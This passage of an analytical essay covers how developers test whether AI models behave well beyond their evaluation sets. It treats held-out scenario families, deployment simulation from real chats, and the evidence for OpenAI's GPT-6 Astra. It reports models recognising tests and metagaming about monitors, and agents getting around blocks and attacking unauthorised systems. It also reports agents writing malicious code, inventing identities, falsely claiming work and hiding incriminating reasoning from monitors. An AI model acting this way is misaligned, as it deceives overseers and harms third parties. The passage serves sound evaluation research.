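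Developers may also select against candidate models that talk about being tested. This could produce more natural behaviour if it removed their suspicion, but it could also favour models that recognise a test and say nothing. The results would then look more trustworthy, and developers would no longer see the kind of remarks that led Anthropic to withhold Haiku 4.5's scores.

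## Designs that separate the levels

A model can score well on fresh items because it behaves well in general, because it has learned the plot, or because it recognises a test. To find out which, a tester can give the same models a series of test sets that have less and less in common with the items the developer used for selection:

- **Used items:** the exact questions or scenarios whose scores guided the developer.
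- **New values:** the old template with other names, numbers or companies.
- **Newly written items:** items by writers who have read a few old ones and keep their plot and style, as the writers of GSM1k did.
- **New template:** the same plot, rebuilt by someone who has not seen the old items, so that the layout, tools and order of events differ.
- **Held-out family:** a different, so far unused plot that tests the same target behaviour.
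- **Real use:** inputs sampled from what people actually send.

A drop on new values suggests that the model relied on remembered answers. If the score drops again on newly written items, the model had probably learned the template's solution, which still works with new values. A drop on the new template suggests that the model relied on habits of layout and style that the earlier writers shared. If the score first drops on the held-out family, the model probably relied on knowing the original plot. A drop between the held-out family and real use suggests that it relied on a genre or cue that both plots shared.

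### Comparing drops with a reference model

Each new set may also be harder, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic were. To check for this, the tester needs a reference model that nobody has trained or selected on the family. If both models' scores drop by the same amount, harder items are the likely cause. If the selected model's score drops more, the difference is an estimate of how much of its advantage has disappeared.

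The scores in this table are invented. They give the percentage of runs in which each model behaved well.

| Test set | Selected model | Reference model | Lead | Lead lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used items | 80 | 62 | 18 | – |
| New values | 78 | 61 | 17 | 1 |
| Newly written items | 77 | 61 | 16 | 1 |
| New template | 73 | 59 | 14 | 2 |
| Held-out family | 58 | 53 | 5 | 9 |
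| Real use | 64 | 61 | 3 | 2 |

The selected model loses 15 points when the plot changes. The reference model loses 6, so about 6 of the 15 points reflect a harder test and 9 reflect an advantage specific to the old scenario family. In real use, both models score higher because ordinary inputs are easier. A tester who looked only at the selected model would see an improvement, even though its lead over the reference model shrinks by another 2 points.

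Only 3 points of the original 18-point lead remain in real use. If the developer had stopped after testing on new items, it would have found a 16-point lead and concluded that there was little overfitting.

Percentage points can be misleading near 100%, as they were with the image classifiers, but the choice of scale hardly matters for the scores in the table. The change of family accounts for 60% of the lost lead in percentage points and 56% in log odds, which correct for the bunching of high scores.

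A good reference model may be hard to find. An older model may predate the family, but it is usually weaker, and if its score drops more on harder items for that reason, the comparison will hide some of the selected model's overfitting. Another company may have selected its own model on the same public test. For a single round of selection, the developer can use the candidates it tested as a reasonable reference, since their average score is what it would get on average by picking one at random. But those candidates all share any overfitting that the developer's methods inherited from earlier rounds. To measure that, the developer would have to maintain a separate line of models whose development was never influenced by the family's scores.

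### Families as the unit of evidence

With 1,000 independent items in each set, the 9-point loss in the table would have a standard error of about 3 points. The loss is therefore fairly clear for this one held-out family, although the losses of 1 and 2 points could easily be due to chance. But the developer wants to know about plots in general, and another plot might have given a different result.

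Suppose the tester adds two more held-out families, and the selected model's lead shrinks by 2 points in one and 16 in the other. The average drop is still 9 points. Treating all 3,000 items as independent would give a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, but calculating it from the three family results gives 17, so the true average drop could be anywhere from −8 to 26 points. Thousands of extra variants would make each family's result more precise, but there would still be only three results. Ten families with the same spread would reduce the margin to 5 points.

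Data from OpenAI show how much an average and its margin of error can depend on whether runs or tests are the unit of analysis. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. Across 15 scheming tests, it did so in 62% of about 10,000 runs, but one test supplied about 6,000 of those runs and had a rate of 96%. If each test counts equally, the average is 18%, and the median test has a rate of only 5%. The margin of error is about 1 point for the pooled figure, if the runs are independent, and about 16 points for the average over tests. Even 15 may be too high a count, because two of the tests are versions of the same email-scoring task.

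Leave-one-family-out testing applies the same principle to selection. With ten families, the developer picks the best candidate using nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each family has been left out once. The average result on the left-out families estimates how well the selection procedure works on an unfamiliar family. In the variance model, a winner chosen on nine families of 20 items would lead the average candidate by 1.66 on those families and by 1.42 on the left-out one. A much larger gap between the two leads would suggest that families matter more than they do in the model.

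The procedure covers only the final choice among candidates. If the researchers designed the training data with all ten plots in mind, every candidate already reflects the left-out family. A complete version would repeat the data design and training ten times, leaving out a different family each time, which would be very expensive for a large model. Researchers who had already read the omitted plot would also have to keep it from influencing their design.

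### When a held-out family expires

A held-out family stops being held out once its result changes a decision. If a developer adjusts the training data after a poor score on the family, the next model's score on it partly reflects that adjustment. Releasing a model because it passed also counts as a decision, since the developer will probably reuse its methods for the next model. The family stays held out if nobody acts on the result, but developers usually do.

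OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests that were new in this sense, because OpenAI built them after it had finished training the model and they could not have shaped it. In one, an automatic reviewer has just blocked an agent's action. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the block, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. In the other, the agent meets a warning such as an access error. Astra looked for a way past it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. If OpenAI tries to reduce the 19% rate in its next model, the warnings test will no longer be a held-out family for that model.

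A developer could try to keep a scenario family useful for longer by learning only whether a model passed. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout works similarly, but its guarantee depends on the size of the holdout. If the aim is to generalise to new plots, the holdout size is the number of families, and ten families are far too few for a useful guarantee.

Replacing families takes a lot of time and work. Each new family needs a plot, a working environment, a scoring method and checks that the task makes sense. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, although researchers produced hundreds each year. Scores from a new family also can't be compared directly with earlier scores, so the developer has to run both the old and new families on several models to link the results.

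Developers can still run retired families, since a bad score on one would remain a warning.

### Keeping the developer uncertain

The figure for HELM comes from *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues. They ask how to design a benchmark so that a developer who wants a high score does best by improving its model broadly. They describe a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer, who may know others. Their "tasks" are closer to families than to items, and a score is the true average performance on a task, so memorising questions plays no part.

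If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best outcome for society when the evaluator doesn't know every task. Any list may omit an important task, and the model that does best on the list may do badly on that task.

They propose instead that the evaluator keep its collection private and draw one task at random after the developer has committed to a model. The developer then does best by maximising its average score over all the tasks it thinks might come up. If it believes the collection includes tasks the evaluator has never thought of, it will prepare for those too.

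The loss to society compared with the best possible model is at most 4*B* × *d*, where *B* is the largest difference between two models' scores on any task and *d* is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the developer's beliefs and what matters to society. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the bound is informative only when *d* is below a quarter. A developer that expects only staged honeypots would still prepare mainly for them.

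A single random task also gives a noisy score. Drawing more tasks reduces the noise, but each draw reveals more of the collection, and after enough rounds the developer can specialise again. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can counter this by adding tasks in neglected areas, for example after users report failures that no benchmark predicted. Drawing new tests from an unchanged distribution does not help in the same way.

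Truong and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The simulation had 400 tasks and eight underlying skills, four of which the evaluator initially knew how to test. The loss grew with every round if the evaluator didn't add coverage, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With added coverage, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update slowly, which they say is the default for many benchmarks.

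The results depend on what developers believe, which an evaluator can't observe. Private tests also make it harder for the public to check the evaluator's work. Still, the model gives a clear reason to spend money on new scenario families before new items.

### Replaying real conversations

New plots won't help if they all share a cue. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Their 22 conventional test sets covered scheming, cheating, programming, mathematics and other subjects. The model classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each set as tests, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. If a developer left out each set in turn, the remaining 21 would still be just as recognisable.

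OpenAI's "deployment simulation", published in June 2026, avoids this problem by starting from real conversations. The researchers take a conversation between a user and an existing model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or producing hateful content. The share of replies with a given problem is the forecast of how often it will occur after the new model's release. Once the model is released, they run the same checks on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

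The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. The researchers removed identifying details and left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the most demanding test of the method. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April. The revised forecasts were finished after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

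OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. For a problem that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

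The simulation had mixed results against simpler methods. For GPT-5.4, it beat a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on the registered overall measure. It beat forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers had corrected an error in those forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmed.

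Across three releases, there were 13 cases where a problem's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and difficult prompts did so in 7. This is encouraging, but a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and difficult prompts in 16.

Another limitation is that the same automatic checks produced both the forecast and the "real" rate, so any kind of deception the checks miss would be absent from both. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the simulated conversations resembled real ones, but not that the checks found all the misbehaviour.

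The simulation removed most signs of a test. The table compares GPT-5.2's responses in real conversations, in simulated ones and in the suite of scheming tests.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

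These simulated conversations came from GPT-5.2's own deployment, which probably makes them as natural as possible for that model. A new model has to continue a conversation that an older model began, and the difference in style might look odd.

### Simulating tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A programming agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, and the original files and services may no longer exist. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems instead would risk the damage the test is supposed to predict.

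Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the agent's commands. They used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's programming agent. A judge saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and tried to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original transcript, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of earlier command results, and read-only access to network services. This raised the rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

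That realism did not fully carry over to a newer model. When OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on 54,218 Codex tasks, the judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so some of the difference may come from Astra itself rather than from flaws in the simulation. Still, inputs from real use don't guarantee that a model will treat a task as real when a simulator supplies the results.

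### Public chats as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had shared their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

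For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested on both sources, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for conversations two to three years old. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in the WildChat tests at about the real rate. However, errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents' work, such as false claims to have finished a task. WildChat is mostly short chats and contains little work of that kind.

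Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. They ranked 11 models from several companies by how often a judge found any problem in their WildChat replies. This ranking matched Petri's for 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

This looks like evidence for a large target component, since ordinary chats and staged emergencies have little in common on the surface. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a less optimistic explanation, that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts or too much compliance. In that case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. The models also span several generations, and any two measures that improve over time will tend to rank old and new models in the same order.

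### What real traffic misses

OpenAI estimates that its simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. If the sample contains no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

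Blackmail is an extreme case because very few conversations offer an opportunity for it. Suppose one conversation in ten million does, and the model takes 5% of those opportunities. Measuring the 5% from real traffic would take an enormous sample. A developer could measure it with a honeypot instead, if the model behaves there as it would in real use, but would still need traffic to help estimate how often opportunities arise. In the stepwise comparison, the row for real use would be almost empty for blackmail, so the conclusion would depend mainly on held-out families.

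Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the imbalance. Testers could also build honeypots inside real conversations and workspaces, changing only the event that creates the temptation. Both approaches would reduce artificial cues, but neither covers situations that arise only because a new model has abilities or tools that older models lacked.

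### How far the evidence supports GPT-6 Astra

Developers now combine these designs, as OpenAI does in its claims for Astra, which it calls "our most aligned model". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites both new tests and the Codex simulation, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

After a security incident at Hugging Face that involved very difficult hacking exercises, OpenAI also built a honeypot around similar exercises. It hid a second solution in a system that the agent had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, the effect of those penalties on Astra carried over to a test it was not specifically trained for.

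The UK AI Security Institute tested for the same target behaviour in a different scenario. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, whereas a developer with only the first honeypot would have estimated the rate at zero. In some of these runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project or invented identities to win the trust of the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went outside its assignment in 2 of 500 runs.

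Astra often suspected that the institute's environment was a simulation. It may have attacked only because it believed the targets were fake, in which case the 12% would overstate the danger. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

Apollo Research found low rates of misbehaviour in most of its own tests of Astra, but concluded that these rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, and Apollo had only three days for testing.

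OpenAI replies that its case does not rest on any single result. Astra improved on tests built after training, on tests of deception and in simulated deployment, which OpenAI describes as "some evidence of generalization". OpenAI also warns that zero failures on one test do not show that a model will respect limits elsewhere. This is reasonable, and the tests built after training are good evidence that Astra improved in at least some unfamiliar situations.

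The halving of serious flags is less reliable. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by examining each model's written reasoning, and it separately found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the monitor failed to detect more of Astra's misbehaviour.
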